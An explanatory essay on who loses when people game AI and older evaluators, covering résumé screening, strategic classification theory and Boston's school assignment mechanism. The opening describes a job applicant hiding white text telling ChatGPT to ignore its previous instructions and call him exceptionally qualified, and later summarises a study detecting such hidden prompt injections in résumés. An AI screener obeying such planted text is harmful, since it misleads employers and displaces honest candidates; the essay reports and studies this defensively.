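# Who bears the cost when AI evaluators reward gaming over merit

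## What it means to game an AI evaluator, and who can lose

Gaming an AI evaluator means raising the score an AI system gives without becoming any better at what the score should measure. Employers use such systems to filter and rank job applicants. Other organisations use them, or simpler formulas, to mark essays, rank web pages and decide who can borrow money. The score often determines who gets something that other people also want, so when one person games it successfully, somebody else can lose out.

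In July 2025 Tom Oliver, a 23-year-old looking for an engineering job, added a line of white type to his résumé. A person would not see it on the white page, but software that extracts the file's text would. The line instructed ChatGPT to ignore its previous instructions and reply that the candidate was exceptionally well qualified. Louis Taylor, a recruiter in Britain, found it only because he had turned all the text black for review. According to *Recruiters use AI to scan resumes. Applicants are trying to trick it*, a New York Times article reprinted in The Star, Oliver, who did not get the job, took the idea from TikTok and saw nothing wrong with it because he believed that software, not a person, would screen applicants first.

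### Evaluators, merit and proxies

An evaluator is any system, whether an AI or a simpler formula, whose score or ranking decides who gets something. Merit here means the quality that the evaluator should measure, such as an applicant's ability to do a job or a borrower's likelihood of repaying a loan. The law professors Bambauer and Zarsky (2018), in *The Algorithm Game*, call it the "key characteristic" and point out that nobody can observe it directly. An employer can't see how well an applicant will work next year, for example. The evaluator therefore scores proxies, which are observable features that have tended to go with merit in the past, such as the wording of a résumé or a record of paying off credit cards.

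A person games an evaluator by raising their score, which is a proxy for merit, without raising their merit. If the score rises because their merit did, they have improved. Bambauer and Zarsky give the example of a program that estimates people's health from their food purchases and fitness trackers. Someone who takes up exercise and eats better has improved, while someone who buys carrots, leaves them uneaten and straps the tracker to the dog has gamed the program. Oliver's white line was just as clearly gaming, because it did not make him a better engineer. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) treats a résumé screener as a measuring instrument, which is valid only if relevant qualifications affect the result and irrelevant features do not. A screener fails the second condition if a hidden compliment changes its ranking.

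The general problem is older than AI. In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives this as the law's original form. The popular version, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target, came from writers on audit and education in the 1990s. *What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) uses wedding rings as an example. Ring sales in April predict weddings in June and births a year or so later. A government that restricted ring sales to slow population growth would fail, because couples can marry without a ring and have children without marrying.

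Donald Campbell, an American social scientist, formulated a related law around the same time as Goodhart, and arguably before him. According to this law, the more officials use a number to make social decisions, the greater the pressure to corrupt it and the more it distorts the activity it is meant to track. One of Campbell's examples was a school programme in Texarkana that paid outside contractors according to their pupils' gains on an achievement test. The contractors taught pupils the answers to questions on the test. They defended themselves by pointing out that the agreed goal was a higher score on that test, which they had delivered. Both laws concern how a measure becomes less reliable, and neither covers how the losses are divided among people.

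### Where improvement ends and gaming begins

Few people would defend the Texarkana contractors, but most test preparation is harder to classify. Bambauer and Zarsky count crash courses for the SAT, the American college admission test, as gaming because they are unlikely to make anyone readier for college. Yet a long course may teach the algebra that the test covers, and a student who learns it has improved. Another course may teach students to guess the answer from the way the options look, which is plainly gaming. Many courses also teach the question formats and how to divide time between questions. A nervous student who is new to the format may score below her real ability, and a few hours of practice can raise her score to match it. Her ability has not changed, so by the definition she has gamed the test, even though her score is now more accurate. Koretz (2005), in *Alignment, High Stakes,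 and the Inflation of Test Scores*, argues that matching a test more closely to the syllabus does not by itself protect against inflated scores.

Résumé edits span a similar range. An applicant who kept a shop's accounts may replace "did the books" with "financial reporting" because the advertisement uses that phrase. This change is truthful and common, and it doesn't alter the applicant's merit. Hiding keywords in white text goes further. *The new arms race* (2025), an article from Dartmouth's graduate school, places this practice in a grey area. Some candidates argue that hidden keywords are not lies, since the words relate to the job, while employers compare them to the invisible tags that website owners once stuffed with search terms.

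A more exact test comes from strategic classification, the study of scoring rules when those being scored adapt to them. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, describe a software company that scores applicants partly on their contributions to open-source projects. An applicant learns of this and contributes more. If contributing makes people better engineers, she has improved, because her skill rises along with her score. If skilled engineers merely tend to contribute more, only her score rises, and she has gamed the rule. Her conduct and motive are the same in both cases, which differ only in whether contributing improves skill, something she and the company may not know.

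Miller and colleagues judge a whole rule in the same way, by comparing people's average true quality before and after they respond to it. In their terms, a rule encourages improvement if it raises that average and gaming if it doesn't. They prove that designing a rule that encourages improvement requires solving a causal inference problem. On the practical side, *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) notes that earlier methods separate improvement from manipulation using expert knowledge that is often unavailable.

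Miller and colleagues construct a case in which the evaluator scores only a symptom of skill, which does nothing to produce skill, and people still improve. They improve because faking the symptom alone is harder than changing it together with something that does build skill. The same scoring rule can therefore lead to gaming in one population and improvement in another, depending on how hard each option is for the people in it.

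Miller and colleagues acknowledge that the label "gaming" also carries a moral judgement, usually from the standpoint of whoever runs the evaluator. Natalie Park, who recruits for an e-commerce company, told the New York Times that she rejects candidates when she finds hidden text, but Taylor said that some managers regard the trick as a stroke of genius. Those managers see finding the loophole as evidence of merit, and Bambauer and Zarsky allow that this can be right where an organisation wants people who reach an objective by any means. They use "gaming" neutrally, to cover cheating, harmless tactics and even noble conduct, and this neutral sense is the useful one for tracing who loses.

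### One hundred applicants, ten places

Suppose that one hundred people apply for ten places, and that an honest ranking would order them by merit from 1 to 100. Applicants 12, 19, 27 and 38 game the evaluator and land in the top ten, displacing applicants 7, 8, 9 and 10. The same four people lose their places wherever in the top ten the gamers land. Four gamers can push anyone else down by at most four positions, so applicant 6 falls no lower than tenth, and applicants 1 to 6 keep their places.

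Applicants 7 to 10 suffered displacement, which is when a better-qualified person loses a place because someone else gamed the ranking. Applicant 8 will probably never learn of it, since her rejection looks like any other. Applicant 50 had no place to lose. The employer still fills ten posts, but the average true rank of the people hired goes from 5.5 to 11.7. How much that hurts the employer depends on the difference in merit between rank 8 and rank 27, which could be large or almost nothing. The best applicants are safe only while gamers are few. If ten people from outside the top ten gamed their way in, no honest applicant would get a place.

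Gaming displaces nobody when the applicant would have won a place anyway, as applicant 3 would have. Real rankings also contain mistakes before anyone games them. Castleman and colleagues gave language models pairs of résumés in which one candidate clearly had more of the relevant qualifications, and many of the models did not consistently pick that candidate. If such a mistake leaves a strong applicant in fifteenth place, her gaming may displace someone weaker and bring the result closer to merit than the ranking would have been without gaming.

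Suppose instead that a lender uses a pass mark, approving everyone who scores at least 60 out of 100, and a borrower with an honest score of 55 raises it to 62 by gaming. No other borrower loses a loan. If the gamer defaults, the lender bears the loss for accepting an unqualified person, an error called a false positive. Other borrowers are harmed when the lender notices the extra defaults and raises the mark to 67. Honest borrowers who score between 60 and 66 now fail, and those who would have repaid are false negatives, qualified people whom the lender rejects.

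*Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) derives this response in a formal model. A firm that anticipates gaming sets a higher threshold than one that does not. The higher threshold discourages unqualified people from gaming and gives qualified people more reason to game. But it also strengthens everyone's incentive to improve.

### Who can pay

Four groups can bear the cost of gaming:

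- honest candidates who lose their places;
- honest candidates who must spend money, time or effort to keep up;
- people who rely on the score, such as employers, lenders and people searching the web;
- people who face a wrongful accusation when the evaluator's operator tightens its defences.

The same people are often displaced at one point and spend to keep up at another. If applicants 7 to 10 had also gamed the evaluator, they might have kept their places, and the ranking could have ended up where it started, with eight people out of pocket. One recent graduate told the New York Times that she sent her ordinary résumé to about 60 employers and got one interview. She then added hidden prompts, applied for about 30 more jobs and got six interviews. Her experience is weak evidence that the trick works, because the jobs and the timing differed. Max Leaming, head of data analytics at the staffing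 firm ManpowerGroup, told The Independent that the odds of success are now "incredibly slim". But applicants who hear stories like the graduate's must decide whether to risk staying honest, and believing that others are gaming is enough to make them spend.

The people who rely on a score do not always run the evaluator. A lender that buys credit scores loses money when a borrower with an inflated score defaults, and a person searching the web loses time on a page that used tricks to rank higher. Inside a company, the recruiter who runs the screener may never work with an applicant who gamed it, but the engineering team that the applicant joins will.

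Attempts to detect manipulation can lead to false accusations against honest applicants. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found hidden text in about 1% of nearly 200,000 résumés, mostly planted keywords rather than commands. One of the study's detectors first flags text that is very small, nearly the colour of its background or otherwise close to invisible. A language model then judges whether each flagged passage is attempted manipulation or an accidental artefact, because innocent files can also contain invisible text. Manual checks on a small sample indicated high precision, but any remaining false positive affects an applicant who did nothing wrong, and some recruiters automatically reject résumés in which they find hidden text.

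### Means, knowledge and willingness

Which group a person falls into depends on their gaming cost, meaning the money, time, knowledge, risk or discomfort that gaming requires of them. Bambauer and Zarsky expect wealthier and better-educated people to generally have the advantage because they have more resources for learning complicated rules, but add that poorer people sometimes have more time or a stronger motive. Some people will not game at all because they object to deceit, even when it is legal and harms hardly anyone. Bambauer and Zarsky also suppose, without offering data, that people are quicker to call gaming "cheating" when a low-status person does it and "shrewd" when a high-status person does.

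Tricks differ in how much money, knowledge and willingness they require. A private SAT course costs money. White text is free, and the graduate asked ChatGPT to write her hidden prompts, so she only needed to have heard of the method and be willing to use it. Another candidate hid more than 120 lines of code in the file data of a headshot photograph, which few applicants would know how to do. Where coaching works on an evaluator, places shift towards people with money, and where white text works, they shift towards people who have seen the method on social media and have few scruples about using it.

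### AI evaluators and older scoring rules

AI evaluators include language models that rank résumés, chatbots that answer search queries, and AI-writing detectors. Standardised tests and traditional credit scores use older, simpler rules. Essay scoring and web search belong to both groups, because they began with formulas that counted words or links and moved towards machine learning. Much of the best evidence on who loses comes from the older rules, because people have gamed them for decades and researchers have been able to observe the results.

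That evidence applies in part to AI evaluators. Bambauer and Zarsky argue that human assessors also judge by proxies, even in assessments they call holistic, so replacing the machine with a person would not end gaming. Machines apply one rule more rigidly and uniformly than people do, which makes systematic gaming easier, because a trick that works on one application will probably work on the next thousand. But a candidate cannot give instructions to a multiple-choice exam, and a credit file has no equivalent of Oliver's instruction to ChatGPT. Findings from the older rules are therefore a better guide to how people respond to a score than to which tricks will work on an AI evaluator.

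## How unequal costs of gaming produce unequal errors

If everyone finds gaming equally hard, an evaluator can often correct for expected gaming by raising its pass mark. If some people can game more easily than others, no single pass mark corrects for everyone's gaming. Models from strategic classification show which errors result and whom they harm.

### The evaluator moves first

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) sets out the game on which most later models build. The evaluator, called the Jury, first publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting candidates based on their features. The candidate, called the Contestant, reads the rule and may then change those features at a cost. Candidates want to be accepted, but not at a cost greater than acceptance is worth to them. The evaluator wants its decisions to match what candidates deserved on their original features,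 so gaming adds no merit in this model. Economists call this a Stackelberg competition, in which one player commits first and the other gives the best available response.

Their opening example is school admissions. Children do better at school, on average, if their parents own many books, but if a school selected on this basis, parents would soon buy books that nobody reads. Suppose that the pupils the school wants come from homes that had at least 100 books before anyone gamed, that a book costs £10, and that parents value a place at £500. Parents will then buy up to 50 books, so the school can set its requirement at 150. A family that started with 100 books can just reach it. A family that started with 99 would have to spend £510 and gives up. The school admits exactly the pupils it would have admitted without gaming, but every qualifying family that started with fewer than 150 books has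 to buy more.

Hardt and colleagues prove a general version of this for "separable" costs, which roughly means that each set of features has its own cost and a candidate who changes features incurs the difference. For these costs, an efficient algorithm can find a rule whose accuracy is as close to the best achievable as the evaluator wants. For costs in general, no efficient algorithm can do so unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) still uses their definition of the game and treats finding the best rule as computationally intractable.

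In the school example, every family pays the same price for books and values a place equally. The school could not choose one correct requirement if half the families could buy books for £4 each.

### Two groups and one pass mark

*The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2018) divides candidates into an advantaged group A and a disadvantaged group B. Its "cost condition" is that any rise in score costs a member of B at least as much as it costs a member of A. The condition can hold even when both groups pay the same fee for a course, because the fee is a greater sacrifice for a poorer family. The evaluator knows both groups' costs but must apply one rule to everyone, for example because the law forbids treating the groups differently.

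In a numerical example of the model, groups A and B each have 1,000 candidates, whose honest scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A candidate in either group is qualified if their honest score is at least 0.5. Acceptance is worth 1, and raising a score by x costs 4x in group A and 10x in group B. Members of A will therefore raise their scores by up to 0.25, since 4 × 0.25 = 1, and members of B by up to 0.10.

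If only group A applied, the evaluator could avoid all errors by setting the pass mark at 0.75. A candidate with an honest score of 0.5 could just reach it by gaming, and anyone below 0.5 would fall short. If only group B applied, the error-free pass mark would be 0.60. A's mark is higher because gaming is easier for group A, so its borderline candidates can raise their scores more.

A sensible evaluator keeps the mark between 0.60 and 0.75. Below 0.60 the mark is too lenient for both groups, and lowering it further only lets in more unqualified people. Above 0.75 it is too strict for both, and raising it further only shuts out more qualified people. Between the two, the mark is too lenient for A and too strict for B, so all the false positives are in group A and all the false negatives are in group B. Hu and colleagues prove this by the same steps for any costs that satisfy the cost condition.

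At a pass mark of 0.70, for example, members of A pass with an honest score of at least 0.45, while members of B need at least 0.60. The evaluator accepts 50 unqualified people from A and rejects 100 qualified people from B.

| Pass mark | Lowest honest score that passes in A | Lowest honest score that passes in B | Unqualified people accepted, all in A | Qualified people rejected, all in B | Total errors |
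|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 150 | 0 | 150 |
| 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 100 | 50 | 150 |
| 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 50 | 100 | 150 |
| 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0 | 150 | 150 |

The total number of mistakes is the same for any pass mark t between 0.60 and 0.75. The share of group A that passes without being qualified is 0.75 − t, and the share of group B that fails despite being qualified is t − 0.60. These add up to 0.15, which makes 150 mistakes among 2,000 candidates. The number of mistakes therefore gives no reason to prefer one mark to another, but the choice matters a great deal to the candidates. A mark of 0.60 produces 150 undeserved acceptances in group A, while a mark of 0.75 produces 150 undeserved rejections in group B, which is 30% of B's qualified members.

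The exact tie depends on the groups being equal in size, the scores being evenly spread and the costs rising linearly. Hu and colleagues show that if the costs curve but remain proportional between the groups, the evaluator chooses the mark that is right for B when each further rise in score costs less than the one before, and the mark that is right for A when it costs more. A lender that loses more from a default than from turning away a good borrower would choose 0.75 instead of being indifferent, and so would an evaluator with more candidates from A than from B. In both cases group B bears all the errors.

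Suppose the number of places is fixed at 1,000, one for each qualified candidate. A pass mark of 0.675 fills them with 575 members of A and 425 members of B, so 75 unqualified people from A displace 75 qualified people from B.

Real evaluators usually score several features, some of which are easier to game than others. Hu and colleagues extend the result to this case, assuming linear costs. Candidates put their effort into whichever feature raises the total score most per unit of cost. The evaluator's best rules still produce false positives only in A and false negatives only in B.

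### Helping one group to game can hurt both

Since the errors come from unequal costs, an obvious remedy is to subsidize group B's costs. Suppose the evaluator in the example starts with a pass mark of 0.60 and then covers 60% of B's gaming costs, bringing them down to A's level. A mark of 0.75 is now right for both groups, and if the evaluator adopts it, all 150 errors disappear.

But no candidate is better off. Every qualified member of B already passed when the threshold was 0.60. A member with an honest score of 0.55 used to spend 0.50 to reach 0.60 and must now spend 0.80 to reach 0.75, even with the subsidy. A member with an honest score of 0.70 used to spend nothing and now spends 0.20. In group A, 150 unqualified people lose their places, and many qualified people have to spend more than before.

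If the evaluator had started at 0.75, the same subsidy would have let in 150 qualified members of B without affecting anyone in A. The harm arises because the subsidy gives the evaluator a reason to raise the pass mark.

Hu and colleagues prove that an evaluator may choose a harmful subsidy even when it counts the subsidy as an expense. In their main example, the true threshold is 0.4 for group A and 0.3 for group B, and costs rise steeply at first and then more slowly. Without a subsidy, the evaluator sets the passing score at about 0.398, which classifies everyone in B correctly but admits members of A with honest scores from 0.272 up to 0.4. With a subsidy, it pays about 44% of B's costs and raises the passing score to about 0.546. It then makes no errors in A but rejects qualified members of B with honest scores between 0.3 and 0.348. By their cost formula, a member of B with an honest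 score of 0.35 spends about 0.99 to pass, compared with 0.47 before the subsidy. With 1,000 candidates in each group, the evaluator's errors would fall from 128 to 48, but no candidate in either group would be better off.

The paper gives further examples, including one in which the evaluator counts a false negative as twice as bad as a false positive. It also shows that the evaluator and both groups can all prefer a world where nobody can game. These results prove that such cases exist but don't establish how common they are. An evaluator can avoid the paradox by not becoming stricter in response to the subsidy.

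### What qualified people pay to pass

Counting errors leaves out people like the family that bought 50 unread books and got its place. The evaluator made the right decision about them, but they paid for it. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, measure this cost. For a rule f, they define the individual burden of a person with features x as the lowest cost at which that person could reach features that f accepts:

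b(x) = min c(x, x′), taken over all x′ that f accepts.

The social burden is the average of this over qualified people, whom they label y = 1:

B(f) = E[ b(x) | y = 1 ].

A person who already passes has a burden of zero. If a qualified person would have to spend more to pass than the place is worth, her burden is still the full amount, even though she will not spend it. Milli and colleagues prefer this measure because it does not depend on people responding perfectly to the rule.

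In the two-group example, raising the pass mark from 0.60 to 0.75 increases the average burden on a qualified member of A from 0.04 to 0.25, and on a qualified member of B from 0.10 to 0.625. The evaluator makes 150 mistakes at either mark, but the average burden in each group is about six times as high at the stricter one.

Milli and colleagues prove a general trade-off between accuracy and burden. As the evaluator raises the pass mark above the level that would be best if nobody gamed, accuracy after gaming improves up to a peak and then declines, while the social burden never falls. Any rule that is more accurate than the original one therefore imposes a higher burden. The proof works because the evaluator can only keep out more gamers by raising the mark, and a higher mark never lowers anyone's cost of passing. It assumes that looking like a better prospect always has a cost and looking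 like a worse one has none. If group A applied alone, raising the pass mark from 0.50 to 0.75 would reduce the number of unqualified people let in from 250 to zero and increase the burden from zero to 0.25.

Earlier work on strategic classification generally chose the threshold that maximises accuracy, which also places the highest burden on qualified people among the thresholds worth considering. Milli and colleagues argue that many evaluators should set a lower one. One of their examples is an aid organisation that uses machine learning to direct help after a disaster. The qualified people are those in need, who may find it very hard to change how they appear to the system, so a strict rule would be cruel. But a rule with no defence against gaming would send scarce supplies to people who don't need them.

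They call the difference in burden between groups the social gap. If gaming costs one group κ times as much as another and their qualified members have the same scores, the gap is κ − 1 times the better-off group's burden. Making the rule stricter always widens the gap. In the running example, where κ is 2.5, it is 0.06 at a pass mark of 0.60 and 0.375 at 0.75.

A gap can appear even when gaming costs everyone the same. Milli and colleagues imagine an employer that treats grammatical mistakes in an application as a sign of carelessness. Qualified applicants who are not native speakers make more of these mistakes for reasons other than carelessness, so they start further from the pass mark. They found a similar pattern in about 300,000 American credit scores, where black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid. When they assumed a fixed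 cost for each extra point, the gap between the two groups grew as the lender's threshold rose. Because the costs were assumed, the exercise illustrates the theorem but does not measure what borrowers spend.

### Higher stakes and muddled information

Gaming costs also vary among people within a group, and the evaluator usually cannot see them. In *Muddled Information*, Frankel and Kartik (2019) model people who differ in their natural action, which is what they would do if nobody were judging them, and in their gaming ability, which is how easily they can go beyond it. The evaluator sees only the combined result. They find that as the stakes rise, or as the score becomes easier to manipulate, this result reveals more about gaming ability and less about the natural action.

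Frankel and Kartik's *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019) expresses the mechanism in a simple formula:

score = natural action + m × β × gaming ability.

Here m is how easy the score is to manipulate, and β is how strongly the evaluator's decision depends on the score. Making the prize more valuable has the same effect as increasing m.

For example, one applicant might have a natural action of 70 and a gaming ability of 5, and another 60 and 20. When m × β is zero, they score 70 and 60. At 0.5 they score 72.5 and 70, so the better applicant is still ahead. At 1 they score 75 and 80, and the worse applicant is ahead. Across a whole population, natural action also matters less to scores as m × β rises. If natural action and gaming ability vary equally and independently, natural action accounts for 80% of the variation in scores when m × β is 0.5, 50% at 1 and 20% at 2.

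If everyone had the same ability to game, every score would rise by the same amount and the evaluator could subtract it. So in this model, as in the two-group model, the evaluator loses accuracy because people differ in that ability. An evaluator that repeatedly rewrites its rule to fit the latest behaviour may still end up with a rule that matches merit poorly.

An important exception arises when better-qualified people find it easier to raise their scores. The evaluator can then still tell people apart by how far they raise them. The score works as a signal of merit because less able people find a high score harder to produce. Frankel and Kartik cite the economist Michael Spence's 1973 model as the standard case.

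*Muddled Information* also finds that showing people's results to an additional observer can make those results less informative for the observers who already use them. For instance, if landlords started to choose tenants by credit score, borrowers would have more reason to inflate their scores, and lenders would learn less from the scores.

In both papers the score becomes a worse guide to the natural action, but the evaluator may want to know something else. Reyes, Riehl and Xu (2024), in *Stakes and Signals*, tested the difference using the ENEM, Brazil's national exam for students finishing secondary school. The exam provided information about schools, so many students took it even where little depended on their own result. From 2009 to 2017, Brazil's selective federal universities replaced their own entrance exams with the ENEM, at different times in different states. Similar students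 therefore took the same exam with low stakes in some places and high stakes in others.

The average gap between private and public school students grew by about 10% when the stakes rose, because private school students scored higher. Private schools with a curriculum built around test preparation had especially large gains. Yet the scores also became better predictors of whether students stayed at university and graduated, with correlations rising by roughly 10 to 30%, depending on the outcome. The improvement also appeared among students on the same degree programmes, so it was not simply a result of high scorers getting into different universities. Private school students did better across a wide range of skills, and their gains tended to be larger in skills that predict success at university.

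Reyes and colleagues conclude that a student's ability to prepare for the exam can reflect useful qualities, such as a capacity to learn or a willingness to work. Some of the preparation may have been improvement rather than gaming, and some may have shown merit that students already had. In both cases, the universities received a more informative score while public school students fell further behind, so it would be wrong to assume that less able people displaced all of those students. But the result comes from a broad exam of 180 questions and an essay. There is much less reason to expect it from tricks such as hidden text in a résumé, which demand little learning or work.

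### How far the results depend on the assumptions

The errors divide cleanly between the two groups only if the evaluator knows what gaming costs. In the running example, an evaluator that ignores gaming sets its pass mark at 0.50. It accepts 250 unqualified people from A and 100 from B, and rejects nobody who is qualified. One that greatly overestimates gaming might choose 0.90, rejecting 150 qualified people from A and 300 from B. In each case both groups face the same kind of error, but A, where gaming costs less, still does better, with more wrongful acceptances at the low mark and fewer wrongful rejections at the high one.

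A rough estimate of gaming costs may be enough to improve accuracy. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, deliberately allowing for errors in their estimate of what it would cost spammers to change their messages. The method was more accurate than a standard classifier even when there was only a little gaming. But the experiment measured only accuracy, not which users bore the remaining errors.

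The models also assume that candidates respond in the best possible way, which Milli and colleagues doubt. People often learn to game a rule gradually and from each other, like the self-published romance authors who used private chat groups to share ways of gaming Amazon's book recommendations. An evaluator that sets its passing mark for expert gamers on the first day will reject qualified people who have not yet learned how to respond, so Milli and colleagues suggest raising the mark over time. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) shows that if candidates do not know the rule at all, the evaluator also loses the knowledge it needs of how they will respond.

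If the evaluator could use a different pass mark for each group, 0.75 for A and 0.60 for B, it would make no errors, although many qualified people would still have to game to pass. Hu and colleagues consider such rules unavailable in most settings, particularly where the law protects group membership. With separate pass marks, the evaluator would also misjudge any member of B who could game easily.

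*Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (Penn and Patty, 2026) describes a different form of unequal treatment. It starts from the well-known result that when two groups contain different proportions of qualified people, an evaluator generally cannot give both groups the same error rates and also make acceptance equally informative about merit in each. Gaming doesn't remove this obstacle, since it changes people's features but not the number who are qualified.

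Penn and Patty instead consider people who respond by changing their real behaviour, for example by complying with a regulation. The evaluator first equalises the error rates, partly by randomising some decisions. It then adjusts the stakes, such as the size of a fine or benefit, until both groups behave well equally often. This achieves both kinds of fairness, but the same decision may have different consequences for each group, such as a larger fine for the same violation. Penn and Patty compare this to means-tested benefits and fines that depend on income. They also find that equal stakes are enough in a broad set of circumstances.

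When a trick is free, as hidden text is, the assumption most likely to fail is that disadvantaged people face higher gaming costs. The mathematics depends only on which group has the lower cost, so if the disadvantaged group does, the errors reverse. At a pass mark of 0.70, the evaluator then accepts 50 unqualified members of the disadvantaged group and rejects 100 qualified members of the advantaged group. The social burden also reverses, because qualified people in the advantaged group now face the higher cost of passing.

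Group size also affects errors, separately from gaming costs. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) analyses a majority and a minority with identical qualifications and moderately different gaming costs. An evaluator that maximises its overall accuracy is less accurate for the minority, whether the minority's costs are higher or lower. The majority contributes more to overall accuracy, so the evaluator chooses a pass mark closer to the one that would be most accurate for the majority.

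Braverman and Garg describe lower accuracy as a disadvantage, but its effect on the minority depends on whether the evaluator rejects qualified members or accepts unqualified ones. In the running example, a minority with higher gaming costs would face a pass mark of 0.75, and the evaluator would reject 30% of its qualified members. A minority with lower costs would face a pass mark of 0.60. The evaluator would again make all its mistakes in that group, but only by accepting unqualified members.

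## Unequal knowledge of the rules and unequal willingness to bend them

Even when two people have the same money and time, gaming an evaluator can be harder for one of them, who may not know how it works or may know and object to taking advantage of it. A well-documented case of unequal knowledge comes from Boston's public schools, which for years assigned places by a procedure that involved no AI.

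### How the Boston mechanism punished sincere families

Between 1999 and 2005, Boston assigned more than 75,000 students using what economists now call the Boston mechanism. Families listed up to five schools in order of preference, and each school ranked applicants by priority. Children with a sibling at the school ranked high, children within walking distance had priority for half of the seats, and a lottery number broke ties. The procedure did not measure ability, so in this case priority replaces merit as what should decide who gets a scarce seat.

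*Changing the Boston School Choice Mechanism* (Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues, 2006) describes how the Boston mechanism assigned seats. In the first round, each school considered only the children who had listed it first and gave them seats in priority order, and those seats were final. In the second round, any school with seats left considered the remaining children who had listed it second, and so on. A child who missed her first choice could therefore find her second choice already full of children who had listed it first, even if she had higher priority there than any of them.

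Pathak and Sönmez (2008), in *Leveling the Playing Field*, give an example with three children and three schools, here called Ash, Birch and Cedar, with one seat each. Ana prefers Birch, then Ash, then Cedar. Ben prefers Birch, then Cedar, then Ash. Clara prefers Ash, then Birch, then Cedar. Ash ranks Ben first, then Ana, then Clara. Birch ranks Clara first, then Ben, then Ana.

If all three families list their true preferences, Ben gets Birch, Clara gets Ash and Ana is left with Cedar. Ana's family can avoid this by listing Ash first, because Ana has priority over Clara there. Clara then turns to Birch, where she has the highest priority, but Ben took its only seat in the first round. She ends up at Cedar, her last choice, because her family listed her true preferences.

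Under an alternative procedure called deferred acceptance, schools offer seats provisionally. A rejected child applies to the next school on her list, which compares her with the children it has provisionally accepted. Clara would lose Ash to Ana, apply to Birch and take Ben's seat there, and Ben would then go to Cedar. No family can get a better place under this procedure by misstating its preferences.

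| Child | True order of preference | Boston mechanism, all sincere | Boston mechanism, Ana's family strategises | Deferred acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Birch, Ash, Cedar | Cedar | Ash | Ash |
| Ben | Birch, Cedar, Ash | Birch | Birch | Cedar |
| Clara | Ash, Birch, Cedar | Ash | Cedar | Birch |

Pathak and Sönmez generalise the example by dividing families into sincere ones, who list their true preferences, and sophisticated ones, who choose the best list given what everyone else does. They call an assignment stable if no child would rather be at a school that has an empty seat or has admitted someone with lower priority. They prove a theorem about the outcomes in which no sophisticated family could do better by changing its list. These are exactly the assignments that would be stable if sincere children had lower priority than all sophisticated children at every school except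 their own first choice. Clara's official priority at Birch did not help her because her family had listed the school second.

Sophisticated families do at least as well under the Boston mechanism as under deferred acceptance, as long as they settle on the equilibrium that suits them best. A sincere family that becomes sophisticated does at least as well as before, and no family that was already sophisticated gains. Sophisticated families therefore have a reason to keep what they know to themselves.

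Not every sincere family loses, however. A sincere child who lists a school first moves ahead of sincere children who list it second, whatever their official priorities. Babaioff, Gonczarowski and Romm (2020) prove in *Playing on a Level Field* that in large school systems where many children share the same priority, many sincere students can prefer the Boston mechanism and many sophisticated ones can prefer deferred acceptance. The families most at risk are those who list a popular school first and fail to get in.

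### Which families strategised, and why Boston changed the rule

Boston's own school guide advised parents to consider less popular schools for a better chance of getting their "first choice". The West Zone Parents Group, whose roughly 180 members met regularly before admissions time, gave more specific advice, which was to list either an undersubscribed school first, or a popular school first and a safe one second.

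Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues looked for signs of such strategies in applications for the 2001–02 school year. Among applicants to Lyndon, a sought-after elementary school, 151 children listed it first and only 45 listed it second. At Quincy, also sought after, 187 listed it first and 35 second. First-choice applicants filled both schools, so listing either one second was useless, and most parents seem to have known this. The drop was much smaller at popular schools that admitted children from the whole city. Young Achievers had 38 seats, and 132 children listed it first, 79 second and 86 third, though nobody in the last two groups had any chance of getting in. Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues suggest that parents who want a local school can learn from neighbours with slightly older children, but those neighbours may know much less about a school across the city.

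Not knowing the rules hurt some families badly. Among kindergarten applicants, 391 listed oversubscribed schools as their top two choices and had only a lottery number to help them get into the first. Of these, 38% got their first choice, but 29% (115 children) got none of the schools they had listed. Sixty-six of those children stayed in the public system, which sent them to the nearest school with space.

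These 66 children are the clearest victims of the mechanism, but they were only slightly more likely than other Boston students to be black or to receive subsidised school lunches. Even this difference may overstate how closely knowledge of the rules was related to income, because the count leaves out families who could afford to leave for a private school. On this evidence, knowing parents who understood the rules mattered at least as much as having money.

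Simple advice would often have helped. Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues reran the assignment for 159 kindergarten applicants who had got none of their listed schools, changing one child's list at a time by deleting oversubscribed schools from the top. With this change, 64% of them would have got a school they had listed, and for most of those, deleting the first choice was enough. But each of these children would have taken a seat that another child got, so the same advice could not have helped all of them at once.

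In May 2005 the superintendent, Thomas Payzant, recommended replacing the mechanism. The district argued that it favoured families with "the time, resources and knowledge" to do the research, and that a procedure nobody could game would level the playing field. At a public hearing in June, the leader of the West Zone Parents Group asked the city to keep the algorithm and give parents more resources to make an informed choice. Pathak and Sönmez read this as consistent with wanting to keep a strategic advantage. In July the School Committee voted unanimously for deferred acceptance. Families like Ben's, who had benefited when others ranked schools truthfully, stood to lose from the change.

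In Chicago a similar rule harmed children with better scores, so the case is closer to displacement in the strict sense. Pathak and Sönmez report in *School Admissions Reform in Chicago and England* that in 2009 the city collected preferences from about 14,000 applicants to selective high schools, then asked them to submit their lists again under a new procedure. Officials had become concerned that high-scoring children were losing places simply because of the order in which they had listed the schools. Applicants could still game the new procedure.

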